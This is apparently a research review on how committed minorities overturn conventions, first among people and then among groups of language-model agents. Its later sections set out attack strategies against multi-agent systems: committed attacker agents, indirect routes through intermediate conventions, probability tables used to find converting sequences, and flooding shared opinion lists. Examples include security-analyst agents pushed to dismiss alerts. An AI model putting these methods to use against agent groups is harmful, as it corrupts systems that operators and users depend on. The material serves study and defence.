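To test the idea, Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired the players at random and showed them a picture of a face, which stayed the same throughout the game. Both players typed a name for the face at the same time. Each player gained $0.10 if the names matched and lost $0.10 if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018, *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*). Players saw what their partner had typed but did not know who the partner was, how large the group was or whether they had met before.

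Every group soon settled on a name. Once no more than two players were using anything else, the experimenters' confederates began typing a different name, such as "Mary", and kept typing it until the game ended. The experimenters ran five trials, each with two groups of the same size. Confederates made up less than 25% of one group and between 25% and 31% of the other.

All five smaller minorities failed. On average, only 6% of the other players were using the new name in the final round, and those who tried it tended to go back to the old one. All five larger minorities succeeded, meaning that more than half of the other players adopted the new name. With minorities of 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the other players ended up using it, and with a minority of 31%, all of them did. In one case, a failed minority and a successful one differed by a single person.

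The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. No size in between was tested, and none is possible in a group of 20, where four members are 20% and five are 25%. The games were also short, averaging about 45 rounds, and in simulations of that length, minorities of 20% to 30% could either succeed or fail. Ten small groups are good evidence that a tipping point exists, but not enough to locate it precisely. Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a universal value.

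### How much each member remembers

The players were harder to convert than the members of the two-name model because they reacted less strongly to single encounters. Centola and colleagues predicted about 80% of their choices with a simple rule, in which a player remembers the last M names heard from partners and types the most common one. The rule fitted best with M between 9 and 13. In simulations with M = 12, the critical fraction was 24.2%.

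Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, solved this model exactly for large populations. Suppose a share r of all the names spoken are A. A member's memory then works like M random draws, each with probability r of being A. Let Φ(r) be the probability that A is the most common name in that memory, with ties counting as half. If c is again the committed share, the old convention can survive only if the share of A that people hear matches the share that they speak:

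r = c + (1 − c) × Φ(r)

This equation always has the solution r = 1, where everyone says A. If that is the only solution, the minority is certain to win. With a memory of three names, for example, Φ(r) = 3r² − 2r³, and the other solutions disappear when c exceeds 1/9 (11.1%).

In a group of 100 with M = 12, like the human players, 20 committed members are too few to overturn the convention. A typical memory contains two or three A's, and on average only about one of the other 80 members hears enough of them to switch. The group stays there. With 25 committed members, only two or three of the other 75 switch at first, but they raise the share of A that everyone hears from 25% to nearly 28%. This produces more converts, who raise it to 29%, then 30%, and the share keeps rising until the whole group eventually changes.

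The threshold depends heavily on M, the number of names each member remembers. It is zero when M is 1 or 2, so a single committed member eventually wins. It is 31% when M is 25 and about 40% when M is 100, and it approaches 50% as M grows. A small change to the rule can also move it. When Wyse and Foxall changed the M = 2 model so that a member with one A and one B in memory always adopts the next name it hears, the threshold rose from zero to between 7% and 8%.

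They suggest that zero and 50% are the lower and upper limits for real conventions too, but the model can't support this because it assumes that members have no preference between the names. If members valued a match on the old name twice as much as a match on the new one, a member with a very long memory would switch only after hearing the new name more than two thirds of the time. When members instead liked the new name twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10% was enough in simulations by Centola and colleagues with M = 12.

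### Predicting the threshold from incentives

People often prefer one convention over another but may be afraid to switch first. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied this situation with 1,020 students in 54 artificial societies, nearly all with 20 members. In each period, every member met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. The payoffs then changed for one member after another, at random times, until everyone earned more from green. When partners chose different colors, each paid a penalty, which was larger when more of the society chose the other partner's color.

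There was no committed minority in this experiment. The tipping threshold is instead the share of members who must abandon blue before it pays an ordinary member to follow. Let b be the extra benefit of choosing green, p the maximum penalty and q the share already choosing green. If the penalty is proportional to the share on the other side, a member who picks green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − q and then pays p(1 − q), so the expected cost is p(1 − q)². Picking blue has an expected cost of pq². Green becomes the better choice when b exceeds the difference between the two, p(1 − 2q), which gives the formula that Andreoni and colleagues tested:

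threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

If the benefit is 40% of the maximum penalty, the threshold is 30%. The experimenters set the threshold to 23%, 30% or 43% by varying these two amounts. Five of six societies changed at 23%, all six at 30% and none at 43%. In six more societies, the members chose the penalty themselves. Their choices raised the average threshold to 40%, and only one of these societies changed. The experimenters' full model, which also includes members' beliefs about how much their own choice would speed up the change, predicted the outcome in 23 of these 24 societies and in all ten of Centola and colleagues' groups.

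In the model, the chance of change falls sharply once the threshold passes about 35%, because too few members are willing to lose money by going first. But expectations could make up for poor incentives. With the threshold at 43%, five of six societies abandoned blue after a poll in which members stated which color they preferred. Faster information about what others were choosing helped only one of six societies change, probably because it showed the first movers that nobody was following. An attacker who could fake a preference poll might therefore change a group's convention with few committed members, although the experiment did not test this.

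### One committed person among 327

Some models give much lower thresholds. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021) changed the naming game so that a speaker can address several listeners at once. The group can agree on a name only if all the listeners already know it, and even then only with probability β. If they don't agree, everyone keeps all the names they know.

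The simulations used records of conversations among two to five people in a French high school, which researchers had collected with wearable sensors. With β at 0.336, one randomly chosen committed person among 327 (0.3%) got the whole school to adopt the new convention in 95% of the simulations. With β at 1, as in the standard game, the same person failed to do so in an example run.

People become easier to convert when they are more reluctant to settle on one name. Most early conversations are between users of the old name, and in the standard game, someone who has just learned the new name forgets it after the next successful conversation using the old one. A reluctant person usually remembers both and sometimes passes the new name on. If people are too reluctant, though, nobody drops the old name either, and the two names coexist. With 3% of members committed to the new name, both names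 survived at β = 0.28, while the new one took over at β = 0.41.

Group size has a less consistent effect. The range of β in which a minority takes over shrinks when conversations grow from two people to five, but widens again in much larger groups. The 0.3% result depends mainly on reluctance, and talking in groups does not explain it alone. The result comes from simulated people, and Iacopini and colleagues call for experiments to test it.

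### Why field estimates run from 0.3% to 40%

Estimates from studies of real conventions vary just as widely. Iacopini and colleagues cite an analysis of changes in written English and Spanish in which committed minorities as small as 0.3% could impose their usage. They also cite qualitative research on women in corporate leadership that put the critical mass at 30%, and related observational work that put it near 40%.

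These percentages don't all measure the same kind of minority. In a naming game, the minority is the members who never change their minds, while in a study of corporate boards it may be all the women on the board, some of whom may not be trying to change anything. Historical data also can't show what would have happened with a smaller minority, so Centola and colleagues built artificial groups in which they could vary the minority's size.

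The size of the minority needed also depends on the opposition it faces and the convention it promotes. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) finds that a smaller minority is enough when the rest of the population is split among many opinions. *Evolution of opinions on social networks in the presence of competing committed groups* (2011) analyzes the case where the old convention has committed defenders of its own. The new convention may also be more convenient, as Ye and Zino suggest for "solo", which is easier to type on an American keyboard.

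Finally, smaller minorities can succeed if they have more time, so a critical fraction is hard to interpret without a time limit. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated committed agents that move around a network. In many of their settings the minority always won if the simulation ran for long enough, so they measured how long it took instead.

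### Why ten members can succeed where 33 should fail

With a suitable protocol, a group of 100 can tolerate 33 Byzantine members. In the two-name model, ten committed members convert all 90 honest members from B to A, which violates validity.

The ten committed members are also much weaker than Byzantine ones. They say the same thing to everyone, and they don't choose whom they talk to or change tactics as the group responds. Their success doesn't contradict the one-third bound, because the honest members here are not following a suitable protocol. They imitate recent partners without checking how much of the group supports the change. Two conversations can be enough to convert a member in the naming game, and a human player with a memory of 12 may switch after hearing the new name seven times.

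Suppose instead that each member switched to A only after hearing it from 34 different members. If at most 33 are compromised, no honest member can be the first to switch, and the old name survives however long the attackers keep trying. This rule, a quorum, counts each member once, however often it speaks. Centola and colleagues' players couldn't tell whether they had met a partner before, so one persistent confederate could fill several places in the same player's memory. Speaking more often than other members would also help a confederate fill more of those places.

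Counting to 34 protects only a group that already agrees. A divided group still needs the extra rounds of messages that classical protocols use.

This difference also explains why a critical fraction can exceed one third. A member with a very long memory in effect polls the whole group, so the threshold approaches 50%. A single majority vote gives similar protection. If 51 honest members all vote for B, the other 49 can't outvote them, even by equivocating. The one-third bound is lower because the protocol must also get divided honest members to agree despite attackers who may do anything.

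The table applies these rules to a group of 100 in which every honest member starts with the old name. The figures for imitation come from models of large populations, so chance would make them less exact in a real group of 100.

| How honest members choose | Committed members needed to overturn the convention | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the last name heard | 1, given enough time | Wyse and Foxall |
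| Learn a second name, then keep whichever one succeeds | 10 | Xie and colleagues |
| Most common of the last 3 names heard | 12 | Wyse and Foxall |
| Most common of the last 12 | 25 | Centola and colleagues |
| Most common of the last 25 | 31 | Wyse and Foxall |
| Most common of the last 100 | About 40 | Centola and colleagues |
| One majority vote among all 100 | 51 | Arithmetic |
| A classical protocol with unsigned messages | More than 33, whatever the attackers do | Pease and colleagues |

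Unlike the last row, the rows for imitation are not guarantees. Nine committed members may still overturn the two-name convention with luck or enough time, and they may need less of either if they can speak more often or choose their listeners.

### When a convention ought to change

Whether overturning a convention counts as a failure depends on what the convention is for. A player in the naming game earns the same $0.10 for matching on "Mary" as on any other name, so the honest players lose money only during the change. The payment agents would lose more if a minority taught them to approve invoices without purchase orders.

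A group that never changed its conventions would resist every minority, but it would also keep its bad conventions. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* lists smoking in public places and opposition to same-sex marriage among the norms that many societies have abandoned, and notes that people often lose out by going first, even when they share reasons to change. All six of Andreoni and colleagues' societies with a threshold of 43% stayed with blue, even though every member eventually stood to earn more from green.

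Validity does not require a group to keep its old convention. If all the honest members now want A, a new run of the protocol must choose A. The difficulty comes when only some of them do. Suppose a group of 100 members, 33 of them compromised, can change a convention only when a fixed number declare support. If that number is 34, the attackers need one honest supporter to force a change. If it is 67, they need 34, a majority of the 67 honest members. But the attackers can then withhold their support, so that a single honest member who prefers the old convention can block a change.

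## How small a minority can overturn a convention among language model agents?

In models of human conventions, every member of the group follows a simple rule, such as repeating the most common of the last 12 names it heard. A language model agent instead reads a description of its recent rounds and produces an answer, and its training determines how much weight each round gets. Researchers therefore have to measure the critical fraction separately for each model, and their results range from zero to two thirds of the group.

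### From one agent in 48 to 16 in 24

Ashery and colleagues used a naming game much like the one in which a minority of about 25% could overturn a convention among people. The agents chose letters instead of typing names, and both partners gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. In its prompt, each agent saw its last few rounds, with both players' letters and the points won or lost, and was asked which letter "Player 1" should pick to earn the most points.

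The prompt described 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2 and never mentioned a larger group, so an agent's different partners looked like a single partner. An agent whose only partner seems to have switched letters has a good reason to switch too. The agents also couldn't reason at length, because they had to give the answer before the reasons and the program cut off each reply after six tokens (words or parts of words).

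Every group consisted of copies of one model: Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 from Meta, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. In the attack experiments, the Llama 3 groups had 48 agents that remembered three rounds, and the other groups had 24 agents that remembered five.

When groups started with empty memories and chose between the letters Q and M, they usually settled on M. All 40 Llama 3 groups and all 40 Llama 3.1 groups did, along with 36 of 40 Llama 2 groups and 26 of 40 Claude groups. Ashery and colleagues call M the strong convention and Q the weak one.

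To find out how many attackers each convention could withstand, they filled every agent's memory with successful rounds on one letter, then made some of the agents always play the other letter. A convention counted as overturned once 95% of recent interactions (the last 72 in a group of 24) were matches again. For every model except Llama 3, this had to happen within the time it took each agent to play about 60 games.

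| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn Q (weak) | Committed agents needed to overturn M (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The widely quoted figure of 2% is thus a single agent in 48, and it rests on only three runs, against ten for the other models. If one attacker succeeded only half the time, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of all three runs succeeding. The 95% test also can't detect this flip by itself, because a single committed agent takes part in only about 4% of interactions, so about 96% would be matches even if no other agent changed. But Ashery and colleagues also tracked which letter the agents chose, and they report that the whole group adopted the new one. Since an attack needs at least one agent,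 a larger group of the same model might be overturned by an even smaller share.

At the other extreme, 16 of the 24 Llama 2 agents had to be committed to Q before the other eight gave up M. With 15, an agent that kept saying M would have met a committed agent in about 65% of its games and lost points each time. In the memory models, the threshold can't exceed 50% when members like both names equally, so imitation alone can't explain a higher one. Llama 2 also did worst on test questions about the game, particularly on counting how often a player had chosen a letter.

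Claude is the only model for which both letters were equally hard to overturn. It also had the weakest preference, with its groups splitting 26 to 14 in favor of M. A fair coin tossed 40 times gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so the Claude groups may not have preferred M.

### How a preference appears by the third round

The groups' preference for M does not come from the individual agents' first choices. Llama 3 agents with empty memories picked M slightly less than half the time, in 2,435 of 5,000 trials, yet every Llama 3 group settled on M. The order of the letters in the prompt can't explain the preference either, because the software shuffled them for each agent in every round.

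Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in Llama 3.1 by recording what an agent does after each possible history. With no history, the agent picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, too close to half to count as a preference.

In its second round, the agent has one game in its memory. It almost always repeats its letter if the two letters matched and switches to its partner's if they didn't. The four possible memories are about equally likely, and the agent outputs M 48.7% of the time on average across them, so there is still no clear preference.

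By the third round, the agent no longer treats the two letters alike. The table shows how often it next chooses the letter its latest partner said. If it treated the letters alike, the two columns would show the same figure.

| The agent's two remembered games | Latest partner said M | Latest partner said Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| A match, then a mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
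| A mismatch, then a match | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |

M has the advantage in every row, by far the largest after two mismatches. Averaged over these eight memories, the agent now says M 56.3% of the time. Its later partners hear M more often and win more games with it, so they say it more often too. A developer who tested one agent with an empty memory would not have noticed anything unusual.

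It is not clear why the model treats the letters differently. Ashery and colleagues ruled out one explanation, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They repeated the test on the version of Llama 3.1 without that training, using two random strings of characters instead of letters. This version developed a preference even sooner, choosing one string 63% of the time in its second round. Groups of Llama 3 agents also developed preferences when they chose between random strings and when the prompt was worded in two other ways.

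### A convention that collapses without attackers

When all 24 Llama 3.1 agents started out using Q and none was committed to M, the group switched to M immediately. The table of memories suggests how this can happen.

Even after two matches on Q, an agent says M 1.1% of the time. If the rate is the same after five matches, one of the 24 agents says M about once every 45 interactions. Its partner then remembers a match followed by a mismatch and says M next with a probability of 93.6%. An agent that switched to M after hearing it from a partner, and then met an agent still using Q, remembers two mismatches and says M again with a probability of 54.9%. Each agent that says M therefore leads, on average, to about 1.5 agents saying it next (0.936 + 0.549), so M spreads.

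In a group that uses M, the same calculation for a stray Q gives slightly less than one (0.841 + 0.152), so the Q dies out. Strays are also rarer in this group, since an agent with two matches on M says Q only 0.1% of the time. The calculation is rough because it assumes a memory of two games, while agents in the collapsing group remembered five, but it shows how small differences in individual behavior can determine whether a convention survives.

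It also helps explain the Llama 3 result. Llama 3 groups stayed on Q when left alone, but one committed agent was enough to move them to M. If the agents rarely deviate by themselves, a weak convention can last until someone else deviates the first few times, and an attacker that always says M does so continually.

### Larger groups follow the preference more reliably

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, the same research team (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) then studied how these preferences change with group size. Running thousands of language model agents would be very expensive, so the team replaced each model with a lookup table. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five games can have only 1,365 different memories. For each memory, the team recorded the probability that the model would choose each word, and a simulated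 agent with that memory picks its word using those probabilities. In tests, groups simulated this way behaved much like groups that queried the model every time.

They built tables for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, and used eleven word pairs, such as "man" and "woman", from a test for stereotypes. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed the agents' initial preference, and sometimes created a new one. Individual agents of all four models had nearly the same initial tendency between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ and Phi-4 tended toward "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 tended toward "his".

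In small groups, chance often decides the outcome, because a word that gets a few early matches can fill everyone's memory before the agents' preference has much effect. Chance matters less as the group grows. When GPT-4o agents chose between "African" and "White", they settled on "African" in 60% of groups of three, 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of a hundred and all groups of a thousand. For other models and words, the size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000. Group size can even reverse the preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent favored "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favored "gay".

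For very large groups, Flint and colleagues wrote an equation for the share of agents with each memory. If xₖ is the share with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j, then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The first term counts agents whose memory changes because they have just played. The sums count agents that reach memory k through any possible meeting. In a group with a settled convention, every agent's memory contains only one word, and the equation shows whether a small deviation from that state grows or dies out.

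For most combinations of model and word pair, the strong convention was stable. The weak one was stable only in some cases. Where both were stable, large groups still chose the strong one because of where they started. A few large Llama 3.1 groups never settled on a convention. For "less" and "more", both conventions were unstable, so the group moved away from either one and kept using both words.

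This matters for attacks because a large group left to itself normally settles on the convention that is harder to overturn. A weak convention usually has to come from outside, for example from the people who set up the agents. The firms in the payment example might instruct their agents never to approve an invoice without a purchase order. If the agents' interactions happened to favor approving such invoices, a very small minority could overturn the rule. These experiments used single words with no consequences, so they can't show whether the same is true of real rules.

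### Measurements on other models

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same lookup tables to measure critical fractions in groups of 10,000 agents. A minority counted as large enough if it overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs. The table gives the median across the word pairs for groups in which any agent could meet any other. Restricting which agents can meet changes these figures.

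| Model | To overturn the weak word | To overturn the strong word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 16.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 23.0% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4 | 26.2% | 28.8% |

The weak word was easier to overturn in 34 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, with four ties. One Llama 3.1 convention again fell without any attackers, when groups that started with "short" switched to "tall". The medians exclude such cases.

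For Llama 3.1's strong convention, the median of 23.7% is well below the 42% that Ashery and colleagues found with the letter M. The two experiments used different words and group sizes, and Passaro and colleagues gave the attackers far longer. A minority that needed 100 games per agent to succeed would have counted as a failure in Ashery and colleagues' earlier experiment.

An independent test gave a narrower range. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran groups of 24 agents on models small enough to fit on one consumer graphics card, with ten names to choose from and committed minorities of 10% to 40%. The smallest minority that overturned the convention was 20% for two models, 30% for two and 40% for three. Two more models formed conventions that even 40% could not overturn, two never formed one, and one was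 not part of this test. A 10% minority did not overturn any model's convention, whereas single agents or very small shares had been enough to overturn some weak conventions in the other studies.

Bin Tareaf also showed that details of the prompt can change the outcome. Phi-3 agents formed a convention in 90% of runs when a sentence described their character, and in none when a table gave the same information. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller version of the model above, never formed a convention in the standard setup but always did when the prompt described the agents as self-interested. The standard setup also listed the ten names in the same order for every agent, which gave them an easy way to coordinate. When each agent got its own order, agents running seven of the eight models still agreed every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. A critical fraction measured with one prompt may therefore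 not hold for another, even with the same model.

Another such detail is the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Ashery and colleagues kept it at 0.5. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, varied it from 0.05 to 2. In their game, a listener answers yes or no to a proposed word, and after a yes, both agents discard all their other words. At the highest temperature, Llama 3.1 8B agents at first said yes to about half of the words they didn't know, while Mistral 7B agents rarely did so at any temperature.

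De Nobili and colleagues did not test committed minorities, but this behavior should make an attack easier, because an agent that accepts an unknown word needs only one encounter to convert, while a member of the two-name model needs at least two. Part of the effect may come from the wording of the prompt, which asked whether to add the word to the agent's list. "Yes" was therefore a reasonable answer to a new word, and "no" to one already there.

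None of these experiments used a model released in 2026, and the models made their choices with little or no written reasoning. QwQ-32B is trained to reason at length before answering, but the lookup table contains only the probabilities of its immediate answers. The existing figures therefore don't show whether today's agents would notice that a few partners keep repeating a losing word and ignore them, or see a reason to go along.

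### Could the models be repeating what they have read?

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the results of Ashery and colleagues might reflect the models' training data. Papers on the naming game have been online for years, and a model that recognized the game could reproduce the published outcome without negotiating.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination is a risk, but point to collective preferences that appear even when individual agents have none, and to small minorities that overturn conventions. The first point is fairly convincing, since nothing in the literature on human naming games would lead Llama 3.1 to prefer M to Q. The second is less convincing, because tipping points are among the best-known results in that literature.

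For someone protecting a group of agents, the dispute matters mainly when applying the figures elsewhere. Even if the agents changed their convention because they recognized a famous experiment, the convention was still overturned. But an attack on a payment system doesn't look like a naming game, so agents that were relying on their memory of the experiment might behave quite differently there.

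### How an attacker could need fewer agents

Like the human figures, these critical fractions hold only for attackers that keep repeating one word. An attacker could instead go through a third option. Passaro and colleagues cite a second paper from September 2026 by Flint, Aiello and others, *Indirect tipping*, for the finding that a larger set of conventions opens indirect routes from one to another, which changes how difficult an attack is. Suppose a group of 100 uses A and an attacker wants it to use C. Going straight from A to C might take 30 committed agents. If moving from A to B takes 10 and moving from B to C takes 12, then 12 agents can promote B until everyone uses it and then switch to C. Experiments with only two words can't reveal such a route. A defender who had measured only the direct route would think the group was safe against 12 attackers.

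An attacker could also choose its words according to what each agent remembers. Anyone who can run a model and read its output probabilities can build a 1,365-entry table like the one Flint and colleagues built, and look for the sequence of words that converts an agent most reliably. Like the human players, the agents can't recognize a partner they have met before, so an attacker that arranged to meet the same agent five times in a row would control everything that agent remembers hearing.

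In practice, agents also exchange whole sentences, so an attacker can argue, invent evidence or insert instructions. Flint and colleagues tried a version in which the agents gave short reasons for their choices, and preferences still grew stronger with group size, but no agent in that version was trying to mislead the group. For an attacker, the simple strategy has the advantage of needing no malicious text, since each message is an ordinary word that an honest agent might also have chosen.

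Each group in these experiments consisted of copies of one model, so its agents shared the same weaknesses and the same collective preference. A group that mixed models could be harder or easier to attack. If half of a group ran on QwQ and half on GPT-4o, the two halves would tend to favor different words when choosing between "her" and "his". An attacker promoting either word would have help from one half and resistance from the other.

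Finally, the prompts told the agents to earn points by matching, but many real conventions have no such reward. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, describes Emergence World, an experiment that followed eight small populations of agents for days or weeks. In one of them, agents began to call independent reviewers "cold hands", and the phrase spread although nobody had asked for new expressions or rewarded them. An agent that stops using such a phrase loses no points, so the phrase might be easier to change than a letter worth 100 points a round. But agents that use it in their work may keep finding it in their notes and old messages, long after agents that remember only five games would have forgotten it.

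## Can the tipping point be predicted, and does the damage last after the attackers leave?

Critical fractions for groups of language model agents range from 2% to 67%, so a figure measured on one group is of little use for predicting another's. Attacking every new system to find its limit would be slow and might damage the system. A developer would rather measure how strongly the agents follow one another and calculate what an attack would do. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* and found that a temporary attack can change a group permanently. Magistrali and Shani (2026) took a similar approach in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* but found that groups drift back once the attack ends.

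### How strongly an agent follows the crowd

De Marzo and colleagues gave groups of agents, usually 50, a choice between two opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At each step, the software picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, and prompted it to choose which opinion to support. The agent had no memory and was not shown its own previous opinion. Nothing in the prompt rewarded agreement.

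They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political, and one curve fitted almost every case. Call the opinions A and B, and let m be the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B. It is +1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B, and 0 if the group is evenly split. The probability that an agent picks A is

P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1. The number β measures conformity. If it is zero, the agent in effect tosses a coin, and if it is large, the agent nearly always joins the majority. The number h measures bias, with a positive value favoring A. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with any outside field.

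For example, an agent with β = 2 and h = 0.1 picks A 60% of the time when the others are evenly split. It picks A 92% of the time when three quarters of them support A, and 17% of the time when only one quarter do.

### How many attackers it takes

A group settles when its members' choices reproduce the balance of opinion they see, which means that

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

With β = 2 and h = 0.1, a group of 100 agents has two stable states, one with about 99 agents supporting A and the other with about 96 supporting B. The group drifts toward A if fewer than about 60 agents support B, and toward B if more do.

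Now suppose the group supports A, and an attacker adds committed agents that always support B. Let z be the number of attackers per honest agent, and keep m for the balance among the honest agents alone. The honest agents see the balance of the whole group, M = (m − z)/(1 + z), and respond to that. Their choices reproduce what they see when

M(1 + z) + z = tanh[β(M + h)]

Plotted against M, the left side is a straight line and the right side is an S-curve. With few attackers, the line crosses the curve near the top, where most honest agents still support A. Each extra attacker lifts and steepens the line. Eventually it only touches the curve, and with one more attacker the upper crossing disappears. Where the line touches the curve, the two have the same slope:

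1 + z = β(1 − tanh²[β(M + h)])

Solving the two equations together gives a tipping point of about 0.28 attackers per honest agent for β = 2 and h = 0.1. If 28 attackers join 100 honest agents, about 83 of the honest agents should keep supporting A, but if 29 join, making up 22% of all agents, about 97 should switch to B.

The table applies the same equations to other values. In each case, the group starts out supporting A, and its bias also favors A.

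| Conformity β | Bias h | Attackers needed, as a share of all agents | After the attackers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 11% | Returns to A |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 16% | Stays with B |
| 2 | 0.1 | 22% | Stays with B |
| 3 | 0.1 | 30% | Stays with B |
| 2 | 0.3 | 35% | Returns to A |

More conformity makes a group harder to tip, because each honest agent is surrounded by others that still support A. But conformity also makes the damage harder to undo. A stronger bias makes the group harder to tip and the damage easier to undo.

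### Damage that outlasts the attack

When the 29 attackers leave, about 96 of the 100 honest agents keep supporting B, because each one sees a list in which nearly everyone else supports B, and conforms. The agents have no memory, so only the list preserves the change. A fresh honest agent would read the same list and give the same answer, so replacing agents on a schedule would not by itself repair the group. The operator would have to bring support for B below about 60%, for example by resetting the list to an even split. Alternatively, the same equations predict that about 11 agents committed to A (10% of the total) would be enough to tip the group back.

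Damage lasts only if β is greater than 1 and the bias is weaker than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27.

De Marzo and colleagues demonstrated both outcomes with 50 honest agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B. These agents always settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started from an even split. The experimenters added 35 attackers (41% of all agents) that supported "biological sex classification". The honest agents switched to that opinion and did not switch back after the attackers left. On renewable energy, even 225 attackers (82% of all agents) had only a temporary effect. The experimenters chose these two numbers for the demonstration, so neither is a minimum. They report that fewer than ten attackers per 100 honest agents (less than about 9% of all agents) were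 enough for some opinion pairs.

Here, a group is called misaligned when it holds the opinion its members would not have reached if they had started evenly split. That opinion isn't necessarily wrong. If a model's own bias were harmful, the same attack would improve the group.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs met the condition for lasting damage with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. To check the condition, the experimenters started groups with 95% of agents on the disfavored opinion. The groups generally stayed there when the equations predicted they would and recovered otherwise. Observed tipping points also clustered around the predicted ones. But rewording the prompt changed β and h enough to alter whether some opinion pairs met the condition, so a developer would have to measure β and h with the prompt the agents use.

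An attacker may not need to control any agents. The honest agents respond to the list, so an attacker who can add false entries to it, or post often enough to fill it, has the same effect as a larger minority of compromised agents.

A developer can't count on a large group being safer. In the 2026 experiments, which used newer models and meaningful opinions, β stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, while the bias tended to weaken. Both changes make lasting damage more likely. Earlier work had suggested that large groups might be safer because their members conform less. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) reports the same kind of experiment with meaningless letters as opinions. For most models, β fell as the group grew, until the group could no longer reach unanimity in any reasonable time. This happened at about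 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no such limit in groups of up to 1,000.

### Forecasting an attack from ordinary logs

Magistrali and Shani give their agents a job closer to real work. Twelve agents running Llama 3.1 8B act as security analysts, and each must either escalate an alert for human review or dismiss it. In each round, the software forms 12 random pairs. Partners decide without seeing each other's choice, and the experimenters tell them in the prompt that they will gain 100 points if their choices match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. After 15 rounds without attackers, the experimenters replace some agents with committed agents that always dismiss alerts.

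All the agents in a run see the same alert. Two of the alerts describe a data transfer to an approved backup company and differ only in a minor log entry, which is missing from one and late in the other. An agent deciding alone dismisses them at similar rates, 39% and 34%. In groups without attackers, the dismissal rates are about 26% and 54%. Testing agents one at a time would therefore have given a poor forecast, so Magistrali and Shani used logs of the agents working together.

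From those logs, they calculated how often an agent dismisses the alert depending on how many of its last five partners did. For the alert with the missing entry, the rates are 21%, 22%, 27%, 35%, 49% and 66% for zero through five partners. This response curve is like De Marzo and colleagues' S-curve, but is based on five remembered encounters instead of a full list.

The forecast is based on finding a dismissal rate that sustains itself. Suppose the honest agents dismiss the alert 24.5% of the time. The number of dismissals in an agent's memory then varies like the number of heads in five tosses of a biased coin. Averaging the six response rates, weighted by how often each number occurs, gives 24.5% again, so the group stays at that rate.

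If attackers replace six of the twelve agents (50%), six of an honest agent's 11 possible partners always dismiss, so dismissals make up 66% of what it sees. That raises its own dismissal rate to 41%. The other honest agents also dismiss more often, which raises the rate to 46%, then 47%, until it settles at 48%.

The table shows how such forecasts did on the alert whose log entry arrived late. Without attackers, honest agents dismissed it about 53% of the time. Magistrali and Shani recorded every forecast before running the attack.

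| All agents | Attackers | Forecast dismissal rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 (17%) | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 12 | 4 (33%) | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 12 | 5 (42%) | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| 24 | 8 (33%) | 65.8% | 63.3% |
| 24 | 12 (50%) | 71.0% | 68.1% |
| 48 | 16 (33%) | 65.6% | 62.6% |
| 48 | 24 (50%) | 70.7% | 67.4% |

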